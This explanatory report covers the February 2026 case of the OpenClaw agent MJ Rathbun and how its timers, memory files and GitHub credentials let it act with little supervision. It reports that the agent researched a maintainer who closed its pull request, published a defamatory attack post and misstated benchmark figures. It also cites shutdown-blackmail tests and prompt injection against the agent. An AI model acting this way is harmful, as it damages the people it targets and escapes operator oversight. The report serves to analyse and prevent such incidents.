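# OpenClaw, Moltbook and the MJ Rathbun agent: how it could act with little human oversight

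## The February 2026 incident and the software involved

MJ Rathbun was an AI agent that offered code to scientific software projects in early 2026. It became known for a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer at the plotting library Matplotlib who had refused its contribution. The post, published on 11 February 2026, ran to about 1,100 words and accused him by name of prejudice and insecurity. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work unattended on a person's computer. The person who had set it up came forward anonymously six days later and denied having ordered the post or read it before publication. If the denial is true, the agent researched Shambaugh and published the post without any person deciding that it should.

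A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. On its own it can only produce text, such as prose, computer code or commands. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions, carries them out with software tools and reads the results. If those tools include a command line, the model's text can change files, send messages or publish a web page. The operator is the person who sets up an agent, pays for it and can change or stop it.

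The quarrel began on GitHub, a website where programmers keep code and discuss changes to it. Matplotlib is open source, so anyone may read its code and propose changes. A proposed set of changes is called a pull request. Anyone can comment on it, but it goes into the project only if it is accepted by a maintainer, one of the people who review contributions and decide on them. A maintainer who turns a pull request down closes it. Projects also keep a public list of faults and tasks, each of which GitHub calls an issue.

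### The pull request and Matplotlib's rule

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month according to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). It fitted the mission Rathbun described on its GitHub profile, crabby-rathbun, which was to find small bugs and tasks in public scientific and engineering code, especially in computational physics and chemistry. The account also held copies of several chemistry and materials projects. The agent shares its name with Mary Jane Rathbun (1860–1943), a zoologist who studied crustaceans at the Smithsonian Institution, as a reader pointed out under one of Shambaugh's posts. Crabs and lobsters are a running joke among OpenClaw's users.

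Issue 31130 proposed a small change to Matplotlib, replacing column_stack, a function from the numerical library NumPy, with a faster equivalent. The original function interleaves numbers in memory, which is slow. The replacement copies them in contiguous blocks and then swaps the rows and columns of the result, which is faster but safe only where the arrays have matching shapes. On 10 February the agent opened pull request 31132 to make the change. MJ Rathbun's *First Open Source Contribution* (2026), a blog post of the same date, records that the agent first wrote a script to replace all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, but the project's automatic tests failed almost at once because some of the arrays did not match. The agent then cut the change down to nine replacements in four files, and the tests passed. Its listed next steps included waiting for a review and looking for more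 tasks of the same kind.

After a short review, Shambaugh closed the pull request, saying the issue was for human contributors. He easily recognised the submitter as an agent. *WTF*, Mossdorf's report for the German technology site heise, quotes the opening of his closing comment, which refers to the agent's own website. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) thought the pull request was clearly AI-generated and noticed the row of crustacean emoji on the submitter's profile.

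The closure was based on matplotlib's requirements that a human be in the loop for any new code and be able to show that they understand the changes. Shambaugh says the requirements exist because coding agents had caused a surge of low-quality contributions to many open-source projects, and volunteers could not keep up with reviewing them. At first the problem was people pasting in chatbot output. In the weeks before the incident, maintainers had started to see agents submitting code with no apparent person behind them.

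The project had also marked this issue "Good first issue", a label for easy tasks that it keeps for newcomers. In the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says that he had found the possible speed-up himself, described the solution and run the benchmarks, and that writing this up took longer than making the change would have. He did this to give a beginner a low-stakes way into the project, with maintainers on hand to help. When an agent takes such a task, a beginner loses the chance to learn from it and the project gains no new contributor. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile and machine-dependent to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

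A commenter on that post saw a contradiction. If a human newcomer would have met the same refusal after the same work, the code could have been rejected on its merits, avoiding the quarrel. That didn't happen partly because the closure, which was based on who was contributing, came before the verdict on the speed-up, which Shambaugh describes as the outcome of further discussion. The agent was therefore probably right that it had received no technical review. But the closure was not necessarily prejudiced, because the requirement for an accountable human applied to any new code, however good.

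### From the attack to the operator's disclosure

The agent responded by publishing a post on its own website titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent alleged that Shambaugh had closed the request because he felt threatened by a program that could do his kind of work, and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom" out of insecurity. It also called him a hypocrite because Matplotlib had accepted a 25% speed-up from him but refused a 36% one from an AI. The agent then commented on the closed pull request with a link to the post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

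The comparison of percentages is weak because the two figures measure different changes to different pieces of code, and the maintainers had objections to the second change that a higher percentage would not have resolved. Shambaugh also says that the agent presented invented details as fact, left out the context of the closure, and searched the wider internet for personal information to use against him.

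The attack came soon after the closure, though the exact gap is uncertain. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a second post dated 11 February, MJ Rathbun wrote that everything from the submission of the code to the public quarrel happened within "the last two hours". That would put the attack less than two hours after the closure, but the figure is a language model's summary of its own work, and the agent reported three replacements in the code in this post but nine in the earlier one. Both posts are time-stamped midnight, so the time stamps establish only the date.

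GitHub's public records also help date the events. In the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh collected the account's activity using a method from a reader, Robert Lehmann. He found 59 hours of continuous activity, from the evening of Tuesday 10 February to the morning of Friday 13 February, with the attack published eight hours in. If both this timeline and the agent's "two hours" are correct, the agent must have submitted the code late on Tuesday and published the attack early on Wednesday. Mossdorf dates the closure to Wednesday, which fits, although events so close to midnight can fall on different days in different time zones.

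Shambaugh replied on the pull request that a public accusation of prejudice was a wholly inappropriate response to a closed contribution. He wrote that such personal attacks would normally lead to an immediate ban, but that he would hold off to see how the situation developed. He added that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. By 12 February the agent had published an apology, "Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned". According to the blogger DeepakNess, it promised to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". The attack post stayed online, however, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

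Shambaugh published his own account on the afternoon of 12 February (UTC), describing himself as the target of an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". The supply chain is the shared code that other software depends on, and maintainers are its gatekeepers because they decide what enters it. He knew of no earlier case outside a laboratory. He compared it to tests at the AI company Anthropic in which models that faced shutdown had threatened to expose an extramarital affair. The cases are only partly alike, because MJ Rathbun published at once instead of first threatening to do so unless it got its way, and the pressure on Shambaugh came from the post itself.

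As the story spread, some coverage added errors. The technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written, then withdrew it and admitted that an AI tool had produced them. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full GitHub discussion. This is only his impression, but it is some evidence that the post could persuade readers who saw it without context.

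The operator said nothing in public during this time. Shambaugh had asked whoever ran the agent to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. When he wrote the third part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* the following week, nobody had done so and the agent was still active. The operator came forward six days after the attack, so on about 17 February. The fourth part reports that the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" in whether an AI could contribute to scientific software, and said it had worked with very little supervision. The operator did not explain why they had kept it running for those six days.

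That fourth part was online by 03:08 UTC on 20 February, when Shambaugh last edited his first post, which links to it. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote about the story on the 19th in *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) and added links to the third and fourth parts on the 20th. Shambaugh had asked the operator to shut the agent down, and he reported that crabby-rathbun had stopped being active on GitHub the day before he wrote, which puts the end of its activity at about 18 or 19 February. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. He stayed in open source, and told the Actuarial Review in an interview on 9 March that he was more excited about volunteering than before.

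### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw was less than three months old at the time of the incident. The software developer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay", and Willison dates the first entry in its code history to 25 November 2025. The public first knew it as Clawdbot, then as Moltbot. *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Steinberger's announcement of the present name on 30 January 2026. According to the newsletter catalaize, in *OpenClaw*, Steinberger gave up "Moltbot" partly because it still left the project open to legal challenge. During the earlier change from Clawdbot to Moltbot, scammers seized the abandoned Clawdbot accounts within seconds and used them to promote a cryptocurrency.

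The project grew unusually fast for an open-source program. At the end of January, Steinberger counted over 100,000 GitHub stars, which users give a project to bookmark it. By 15 February, Willison found 196,000 stars and 10,000 recorded code changes from 600 contributors. In March, a link on the GitHub profile of a user named clawapiorg showed 324,000 stars and 62,500 forks, which are copies of the code made by other users. Stars and forks measure interest, not the number of agents running. Shambaugh wrote in February that hundreds of thousands of personal computers had such software on them, but he gave no source.

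OpenClaw is free to download and works with both commercial language models and open ones that people can run themselves. No company operates the resulting agents, and Shambaugh stressed that no central actor can shut them down. A company that supplies a commercial model could cut off a customer, but only if it noticed the problem. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have switched between models from several providers so that none of them saw everything the agent did. In practice, only the operator was in a position to watch all of the agent's work and stop it.

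Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, which write the posts and replies. It appeared at about the time OpenClaw took its present name, and Shambaugh blamed the two releases together for the sudden increase in agents acting without supervision. MJ Rathbun's operator told Shambaugh that the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on and had absorbed what it read there.

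## How OpenClaw keeps an agent running without prompts

A language model produces text only after a program sends it some. With an ordinary chatbot, that program waits for a person to type each message, so nothing happens while the person is away. OpenClaw also relays messages from people, but it has timers too. When a timer goes off, OpenClaw sends the model a prepared instruction in place of a person's message, and the model can use the same tools to respond. An agent such as MJ Rathbun could therefore read and answer GitHub comments when nobody was talking to it.

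### The gateway and the workspace files

The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that stays running. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway Architecture* (2026), each computer runs one gateway, which holds all the connections to chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage. An operator can therefore give an agent orders from a phone, in an app they already use. According to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the gateway also keeps track of sessions, runs the task schedule and receives automatic notices from other online services. The language model usually runs on the servers of the company that sells access to it, and it receives only what the gateway sends.

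A session is the ongoing record of one conversation. The main session holds the agent's exchanges with its operator, and there can be other sessions too. OpenClaw processes one run at a time in each session. In every run, according to *Agent Loop* (OpenClaw, 2026), OpenClaw receives the message, assembles the text for the model, calls the model, runs any tools the model requests, sends the reply and saves the record, in that order.

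freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* stresses that the model has no access to past conversations, or to its own tools, unless the software puts them into the text at the assembling stage. OpenClaw draws much of this text from the workspace, a folder of plain-text files on the operator's machine. According to OpenClaw's *Agent Workspace*, AGENTS.md contains operating instructions, SOUL.md the agent's personality and limits, USER.md a description of the person it works for, and IDENTITY.md its name and manner. TOOLS.md contains notes on the local software, but these are only guidance, so deleting a tool's entry does not remove the tool.

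Accounts differ on how these files reach the model. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw inserts all five into the model's context on every turn. The paper is the most detailed independent description of the software from that month, based on a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a web page from the same university group, Bau Lab, says that only AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md are loaded automatically, and that AGENTS.md tells the agent to open SOUL.md and its memory files itself. But the page also describes SOUL.md as already present when a turn begins. OpenClaw's documentation agrees with *Agents of Chaos* about SOUL.md.

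In December 2025, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* (2025), the template for new agents, included an instruction for the model to read its long-term memory and the notes for the current and previous day before responding to anything. This instruction seems to have mattered, since an agent's access to its own past depended partly on the model following it.

The operator chooses the model. Shapira and colleagues ran some of their agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others on Kimi K2.5, a model with freely downloadable weights. MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to switch models. Switching does not reset the agent, because its personality and notes are files on the operator's machine. The agent keeps its name and the next model receives the same files, although it may follow those files differently.

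### Tools, skills and the command line

The model responds with either a plain reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a particular tool with particular settings. OpenClaw intercepts the request, carries it out and adds the result to the text, then calls the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without a tool call.

OpenClaw has tools for controlling a web browser, searching memory, sending messages and starting helper agents, but the tool that runs shell commands can do the most. Shell commands, the instructions people type at a command line, can install software and start other programs, so this tool lets the model use nearly everything on the machine. OpenClaw does not need a special feature to publish a blog post or propose a code change if the machine already has a program that can do so.

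Shapira and colleagues report that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can, by default, reach all the files, credentials and services on it, so they put their own agents on separate virtual machines. According to clawapiorg's copy of the project's README, tools in the main session run directly on the host unless the operator configures a sandbox, an isolated environment. Rathbun's operator claimed to have used one.

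A skill, which is simpler than a tool, is a package of written instructions for using a service or program, built around a file named SKILL.md. An email skill might tell the model which commands fetch new messages. *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple computers, reproduces the standing instructions that OpenClaw sent to the model in its experiments. Those instructions list 53 skills. Because a skill is mostly text, anyone who can write clear directions can extend what an agent does.

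Agents can also sometimes install and repair their own tools. Bau Lab's web page describes agents that installed an email system, repaired a broken browser and wrote down the solution for next time, all supposedly without help. Shapira and colleagues report that the same group of agents needed significant human assistance to set up email accounts, that researchers had to install several programs by hand, and that the agents could rarely configure themselves reliably. Their paper is more reliable than the web page, which the agents may have partly written, since it credits them with building "a website about itself". The paper does record some successes, including an agent that set up an email service over several hours by researching providers and fixing its own errors.

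### Heartbeats and cron jobs

OpenClaw had two kinds of timer in early February 2026. One, the heartbeat, woke the agent at a fixed interval. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* (2025), as it read at the time, gives a default of 30 minutes, or one hour if the operator had connected OpenClaw to Anthropic through an account login or a setup token. At each heartbeat, the gateway sent the model a standard instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist in the workspace, and follow it strictly. The instruction also told the model not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", presumably to stop it from restarting finished work at every heartbeat.

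The checklist might include lines about urgent email and blocked tasks. If the file was empty apart from headings, the gateway skipped the run to save money. If the file was missing, the heartbeat still ran and the model decided what to do, so an operator who deleted the checklist to switch the heartbeat off would have given the model more freedom instead.

A cron job, named after an older Unix scheduling program, is a task set to run at a stated time or interval. According to OpenClaw's *Cron Jobs*, a job could run once, repeat at an interval, or follow a calendar pattern such as every Monday at seven o'clock. The gateway stored jobs in a file, so they survived a restart. Each job also included text for the model. A main-session job added this text to the ongoing conversation, normally at the next heartbeat. An isolated job started a new session without any earlier conversation, although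 OpenClaw still loaded the main workspace files, as it did for every session.

OpenClaw's *Cron vs Heartbeat*, a guide from January 2026, recommends the heartbeat for groups of routine checks and cron jobs for tasks that need an exact time or a clean start. The main differences were these:

| | Heartbeat | Cron job in the main session | Isolated cron job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A fixed interval, by default 30 minutes | A set time or interval, then the next heartbeat unless the job asks to run at once | A set time or interval |
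| What the model receives | The conversation so far and the checklist | The conversation so far and the job's text | The job's text, without earlier conversation |
| Model | The main session's, unless the operator sets another for heartbeats | The main session's | Any model the job names |
| Best use | Several routine checks together | Reminders that depend on recent conversation | Exact times, long separate tasks, frequent chores |

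By June 2026, OpenClaw's developers had retired the checklist file, according to OpenClaw's *Retired HEARTBEAT.md workspace file*. The later version of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the heartbeat as a job in the same scheduler as the other jobs. In February, the heartbeat and the scheduler were still separate mechanisms.

### One cycle, from timer to notes

Suppose that an operator has set up an agent on the February software to watch a GitHub account, and that its checklist contains one line, telling it to look for replies to its open pull requests. A cycle goes roughly like this:

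1. The half-hour timer fires. The gateway checks that the main session is free, that the time falls within any active hours the operator has set, and that the checklist has something in it.
2. The gateway assembles the workspace files, the list of tools and skills, the conversation so far and the heartbeat instruction, and sends everything to the model's provider.
3. The model responds with a tool call. It asks for a shell command that fetches recent replies from GitHub.
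4. The host machine runs the command. GitHub returns a few lines of text, which show that a maintainer has closed one of the pull requests and left a comment.
5. OpenClaw adds those lines to the context and calls the model again. The model may ask for another command, perhaps to read the whole discussion or to post an answer, and OpenClaw runs that as well.
6. The model gives a reply without a tool call, and the run ends. At some point before that, it may have used a tool to write a note about the closed pull request in the day's memory file.

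No step in this cycle needs a person, unless the operator has set certain commands to wait for approval. The operator may not hear what the agent did, either. If nothing needs attention, the model is supposed to reply with a fixed all-clear code, which the gateway discards. The gateway also discarded any reply that began or ended with the code and contained no more than 300 other characters. If a model had posted a comment on GitHub, reported it in one short sentence and added the code at the end, the operator would not have received the report.

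At the 30-minute default, the heartbeat timer fires 48 times a day, or 118 times in the 59 hours of activity that Shambaugh traced on Rathbun's account. At the hourly setting, the figures are 24 and 59. The number of actions could be much higher, because a single run may contain dozens of commands and cron jobs run in addition to heartbeats. It could also be much lower, because the gateway skips heartbeats when the checklist is empty. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *HEARTBEAT.md template* contained only comment lines, so that the calls would not begin until someone added a task. If the February template was similar, a new agent did nothing on its heartbeat until its checklist had a task.

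The timers were also unreliable. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and some agents had no working cron jobs for the first few days. An upgrade on 10 February, the day Rathbun opened its pull request to Matplotlib, fixed part of the problem. Before then, a person often noticed the failure and restarted the job or told the agent to check its email. Much of the activity that looked independent in that study therefore involved human intervention.

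Even with the timers repaired, the agents rarely used them to pursue a goal on their own. In principle, an agent could write intermediate steps into its checklist, work through them at successive heartbeats and add new ones as it found them. Shapira and colleagues never saw this happen without explicit instructions from a person. Their agents tended to ask for detailed directions instead, including one that the researchers had told to act autonomously. The researchers compared setting up independent behaviour to traditional programming, except that the operator writes the program in ordinary language.

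### Rathbun's self-managed schedule

Rathbun's operator says they wrote such a program. In the statement Shambaugh published, they recall telling the agent to set up cron reminders for using gh, GitHub's command-line tool. The reminders were to cover checking for mentions, finding projects, copying them, changing the code, opening pull requests and responding to issues. The operator also wanted "reminder/cron-style behaviors for almost everything" and left the agent in charge of them.

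This instruction is much more specific than "act autonomously", which makes the operator's account more plausible given what Shapira and colleagues found. The account is also more plausible because the operator says that when the agent reported a comment or mention, they usually told it to respond without asking. Agents in the study had the same habit of turning to their owners, and Rathbun's operator apparently discouraged it.

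OpenClaw offered its scheduler to the model as a tool, with calls to add, change, run and remove jobs. The model could therefore decide when it ran and what each run was for. With a fixed job to check for mentions every hour, the operator would have made those decisions, and the model would have chosen only how to respond to each mention. The text in a job is the instruction that the model receives when the job runs, so an agent that creates jobs is writing prompts for its own later runs.

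One scheduled job can lead to another. After opening a pull request, the agent can create a one-time job to look for a review in 20 minutes. If the agent finds an objection, it can reply and create another job to check for an answer. The operator asked only for contributions to scientific software, but the agent would then be following one dispute, at intervals it chose and with instructions it wrote. A one-time job disappears from the list after it succeeds, so an operator who checked the schedule the next day might see no sign of it.

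An agent that scheduled its own jobs gained no new passwords or programs by doing so. By default, OpenClaw ran one cron job at a time, and the operator could list the jobs, edit them or switch the scheduler off. Stopping the gateway also stopped all the timers, which ran inside it, but the stored jobs would resume when the gateway restarted. The operator therefore kept full control over the schedule, but had to check it to use that control.

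Shapira and colleagues placed their agents at level two on a scale of autonomy from zero to five. Such agents can send email or run commands by themselves, but they do not reliably recognise when a task exceeds their competence and a person should take over. Letting an agent manage its own schedule does not correct this, and it makes it more likely that no one is present when a person is needed.

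Rathbun's jobs and their intervals are not public. Its long run of activity on GitHub is consistent with frequent scheduled jobs, but a person sending frequent messages could have produced a similar record. It is also unclear from the word "reminders" whether the jobs ran in the main session, where the agent could see the earlier conversation, or in fresh sessions. OpenClaw kept a history of every job's runs on the gateway's machine, though it trimmed the files automatically. Any of Rathbun's files that survive would show which jobs woke the agent and when.

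### How one session affects the next

A new session contains none of the earlier conversation. The main session cannot keep everything either, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. When the record grows too long, OpenClaw compresses the older part. Shortly before doing so, it prompts the model to save anything important, because only what the model has written down survives in detail.

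Shapira and colleagues describe two kinds of notes. Daily logs, one file per date, record events as they happen, and MEMORY.md holds a smaller selection for the long term. The agent is supposed to review the logs periodically and move important items into MEMORY.md. OpenClaw also keeps a searchable index of the notes. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, found that the software splits the notes into chunks and stores each chunk in a database with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search can then find a relevant note even if its wording differs from the query. In the June 2026 version that *MacAgentBench* reproduces, the standing instructions tell the model to search these notes before answering questions about earlier work, decisions or people.

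An agent can carry a rejection from one session to another through its memory files. For example, the agent fetches the comment that closed a pull request, and the model writes a line about it in the daily log. Under the default instructions, the agent reads that log at the start of every new session that day and the next. After that, the line reaches the model only if a search returns it or the agent has copied it into MEMORY.md.

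The wording of the line matters because a later session starts from the note and may never reopen the original comment. "Closed because the project wants a human contributor" describes a rule the next run can respect, while "Closed by a maintainer who rejects AI" presents the maintainer as an opponent. After reading the second version, the next run might write a longer note that also treats the maintainer as an opponent, and the run after it could read that note. The model also receives the personality file each time, so it reads a note about a conflict alongside any advice in that file about conflicts. Rathbun's SOUL.md contained the sentence "These files are your memory" and an instruction to keep them up to date.

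No one has published Rathbun's memory files, so there is no proof that they carried the agent's grievance from one session to the next, although the software made that possible. The attack may not have depended on memory files at all. By the agent's own account, the whole episode took about two hours, in which a half-hourly timer fires only four times, and the run that found the closed pull request could have gone straight on to write the post. Memory is more likely to have played a part over the following days, as the agent apologised and kept submitting code elsewhere. Its blog could have served the same purpose, since the operator had told it to write there often about its work and to reflect on how it could improve. A later session could then read anything it had published about Shambaugh as a record of what had happened, including the parts that were wrong.

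## How the agent held accounts and published on the web

Rathbun's schedule and notes stayed on the operator's machine, but it published its code, comments and blog posts through accounts on public websites. An agent holds an account only in the practical sense that it can use the account's credential. Someone registers the account, and the website issues the credential, such as a password or an access token, which is a long string of characters that programs use in place of a password. The machine stores the credential, and any program that presents it can act as the account. The website attributes those actions to the account holder, and the credential does not show whether a person or a model chose them.

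The model's input does not need to include the credential either. According to the operator, Rathbun worked through gh, GitHub's command-line tool, which stores a token after a single login. When the model outputs a command to post a comment, gh attaches the token and sends the request. A standard gh login gives the token read and write access to all of the account's repositories, which are project folders stored with their history of changes. It also allows the account to open pull requests and comment on other people's public projects. The exact permissions on Rathbun's token are not public, but they must have been about this broad, because the agent did all of these things.

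### Rathbun's accounts

The operator told Shambaugh that the agent had its own accounts so that the operator's personal data could not leak. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* repeats this claim but relies on the same statement. If the claim is true, the separation mainly protected the operator and did nothing for the people the agent wrote about. The agent could not write to anyone in the operator's name, and readers of the attack could not trace its account to a person.

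The evidence for each identity varies:

| Identity | Status |
|---|---|
| GitHub account crabby-rathbun | Confirmed by the public pull request and comments |
| Website at crabby-rathbun.github.io | Confirmed; the address belongs to the GitHub account |
| Email address | At least one must have existed, because GitHub requires it, but the operator's published remarks do not identify it |
| Moltbook account | Reported by the operator |
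| X account | Unconfirmed; Moltbook required one at sign-up, but it may have been the operator's own |

Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132* preserves part of the pull request page as it stood on 20 March 2026. It shows crabby-rathbun as the author and includes the account's user number, 258478242, which stays the same even if the owner changes the username.

It is not clear who registered the agent's GitHub account, and the published remarks do not cover how the agent got the login. The operator says they told the agent to create its website, which it could do with files and commands once it had that login.

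### GitHub's rules on machine accounts

Who registered the account matters because GitHub's terms of service forbid bots from registering accounts but allow "machine accounts", which may perform only automated tasks. A person must set up a machine account, accept the terms on its behalf and supply a valid email address. Several people may direct it, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

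This wording comes from the version that took effect on 27 April 2026, two months after the incident. *Machine Account Limited to One Per User*, an entry from the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes the April change as a new section on AI features, so the account rules were probably the same in February.

The crabby-rathbun account was probably within GitHub's rules if the operator registered it by hand, but not if the agent filled in the sign-up form itself. Either way, GitHub's terms make account holders responsible for everything posted under their accounts and for any resulting harm, so the operator was answerable to GitHub even if they never ordered or read the attack. Because the terms are a contract between GitHub and its users, they give GitHub grounds to remove a post or close an account, but they do not settle whether Shambaugh could win a claim against the operator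 in court.

The agent argued against holding operators responsible. In a comment on its website's repository, which Shambaugh quotes, it wrote that an operator could do little to correct an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". This is wrong, because an operator can stop the gateway or revoke the token, after which the agent can no longer post through gh. The agent also claimed to have deployed itself, and Shambaugh thought the comment too confused to take very seriously.

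The person responsible for an account may still be unknown to the public. GitHub requires a real name only from users who pay for an account or sign up for an organisation. It puts a "bot" label on automated tools that developers register as apps, but a machine account looks the same as a person's. Readers learned from Rathbun's website that it was an agent.

### From a text file to a public page

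The website was built with Quarto, free software that turns plain-text files into web pages and is popular with scientists because the pages can include working code and charts. The agent kept the files in a GitHub repository, and GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, put the web pages online.

To publish, the agent wrote a text file, recorded it in the repository's history (a commit) and sent the commit to GitHub (a push). Quarto has to convert the text into a web page, either on the author's machine before the push or in an automatic job at GitHub afterwards. Once GitHub Pages has the converted page, anyone can open it. Neither an editor nor GitHub reviews it first. GitHub can remove content that breaks the law or its policies, but only after someone notices it.

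This arrangement suits a programmer's blog, and Rathbun had used it that way before publishing the attack through it. Its post of 10 February described a failed test and what it had learned about NumPy.

The operator told Shambaugh that they wanted frequent posts so they could read about what the agent was doing instead of getting messages. The blog therefore served as the operator's progress report, but the operator could read each post only when everyone else could. A private repository would have given them the same reports without making them public.

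The operator's instruction to "document engagement on GitHub" was also broad. A refused pull request counts as engagement, so the agent had already been told to write about it publicly, though it chose what to write about the maintainer.

Either the agent or the operator could have removed the attack the same way it was published, with a push to the repository, though the old text would have stayed in the repository's history unless someone rewrote that too. The operator evidently had access to the site, because their own statement appeared there, so a post's presence on the blog doesn't prove that the agent wrote it.

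Strangers could also reach the agent through the site, because its repository was public and other GitHub users could open pull requests and comment on them. The agent made its remarks about responsibility in discussion number 63. Two readers of Shambaugh's third post reported that people had filled the agent's pages with a string of characters that makes Anthropic's Claude models refuse to continue. One also saw many attempts at prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow a stranger's instructions. Both suggested that the string explained why chatbots stopped working when Shambaugh asked them to research his case. He had attributed this to the subject being sensitive.

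### The agent's log of the attack

The fullest account of how the agent carried out the attack is its own. *Two Hours of War*, which Rathbun published on the same site, includes commands for most of the steps and describes the rest. Under the heading "Counterattack", the agent wrote that it had made the post "a permanent public record". The steps were roughly as follows:

| Step | Program | Ordinary use in coding | Public trace |
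|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch Shambaugh's GitHub profile | gh | Finding out who runs a project | None |
| Search for his issues and pull requests in Matplotlib | gh | Looking for related work | None |
| Fetch the closed pull request and its comments | gh | Reading a review | None |
| Write the post and commit it | A file tool and git | Saving a code change | The commit |
| Push it to the website's repository | git | Sending code to GitHub | The push and the page |
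| Comment on the pull request with a link | gh | Answering a reviewer | The comment |
| Delete the comment and repost it with a working link | Not stated | Correcting a mistake | The second comment |

The agent took every step on GitHub with programs it needed for its ordinary work, and it both commented and pushed as crabby-rathbun. Git, the program that records and sends changes, can use either gh's login or its own key, and the log does not show which it used here. But the agent had already pushed code to its copy of Matplotlib, so it needed no new access to push a post to its website.

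Tighter permissions would have been hard to design. An operator can take away a program's right to comment, but then it cannot answer a reviewer's question about its code. GitHub's permissions distinguish between reading, writing and commenting, but they cannot allow a polite comment while blocking a link to a personal attack. That would have required OpenClaw or a person to check the text.

Public records make parts of the log easier to check. GitHub's public record contains the closed pull request and the comment. Willison quoted the comment on 12 February with a link ending in ".html", which matches the agent's claim that it added that ending after its first link failed. The order of the public steps is also plausible, because the comment links to the post. Shambaugh released the account's activity data for download, so others can check the order against its timestamps.

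The research steps are harder to confirm, since reading a public profile leaves no trace visible to other users. The attack draws on Shambaugh's history of contributions, so the agent must have obtained that history. Shambaugh says the agent also searched the wider internet for personal information, but the log contains only GitHub lookups. Either the agent left a web search out of its summary, or it followed links from his profile, where users often list an employer or a personal site.

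The log also has a smaller gap in its publishing commands. A note describes saving the post in two formats, one for Quarto and one for Jekyll, an older website builder. The command below it adds only files from the Jekyll folder, but the working link leads to the Quarto folder. The agent must have run at least one more command, so the log is abridged.

The pull request also weakens the attack's comparison of the agent's 36% speed-up with Shambaugh's 25%. The log lists the 36% as the agent's own result, but the pull request, in Longterm Wiki's copy, attributes it to Shambaugh's benchmarks in the original issue. In one of the two benchmarks, the running time fell from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. In the other, where NumPy had to stretch an array to fit, it fell from 36.47 to 27.67 microseconds, or 24%. The agent left the second result out of the log, which would have put the change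 slightly behind Shambaugh's.

The agent had trouble running gh and had to use its full location, in a folder called "linuxbrew". Homebrew, a tool for installing software, puts programs there by default on Linux. This supports the operator's description of the set-up, since it means the agent ran on Linux, as it would have on a typical virtual machine, but an ordinary Linux computer would look the same.

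The log ends with the agent's plans to watch whether Shambaugh "responds or doubles down", consider appealing to Matplotlib's other maintainers, and collect further incidents to argue for the rights of AI contributors. The operator could have read the log on the blog they had asked for. By the next day, the agent had published its apology instead.

### GitHub's controls for maintainers

GitHub was looking for ways to reduce unwanted contributions before Rathbun's quarrel with Matplotlib. The Biggish's *GitHub explores disabling pull requests as maintainers drown in AI-generated spam* describes a discussion in which the company considered letting projects disable pull requests, which users had requested since 2016. GitHub released the setting on 13 February, two days after the attack, though the timing was probably a coincidence. According to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring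 pull request access* (2026), a project can disable pull requests altogether or accept them only from collaborators, the people it has already given access.

In June, GitHub added a limit on how many open pull requests a person without write access may have in one project. Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026) reports that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards the user's limit. Projects can exempt people they trust, and drafts do not count. In *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (Moraes and Wolf, 2026), GitHub defended the change on the grounds that contributions had become much easier to produce but not to review. At the end of the month, GitHub also let projects restrict who can open issues, as its *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only* (2026) explains.

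These controls would have done little about Rathbun. A cap stops an account from flooding one project, but the agent's dispute with Matplotlib began with a single pull request. The collaborators-only setting would have kept the agent out, along with the newcomers for whom Matplotlib had reserved the task. One user in GitHub's February discussion called that setting "anti-OSS" (hostile to open-source software) and asked GitHub to detect agents and let projects block only those. Others answered that maintainers had always been free to refuse contributions. None of the settings prevents a rejected contributor from publishing an attack on its own website.

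GitHub is also planning exemptions based on signs of trust, such as an account's age and how many of its pull requests a project has accepted. It is considering limits across projects too, which would be more relevant to an agent like Rathbun that offered code to one project after another.

GitHub sets tighter limits on agents that run on its own systems. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) describes a service in which agents can only read by default, and separate jobs with narrower permissions make the changes. Rathbun, by contrast, could read a page and post about it through the same account. The service's protections do not cover projects that grant write access directly or agents that run on someone's own machine.

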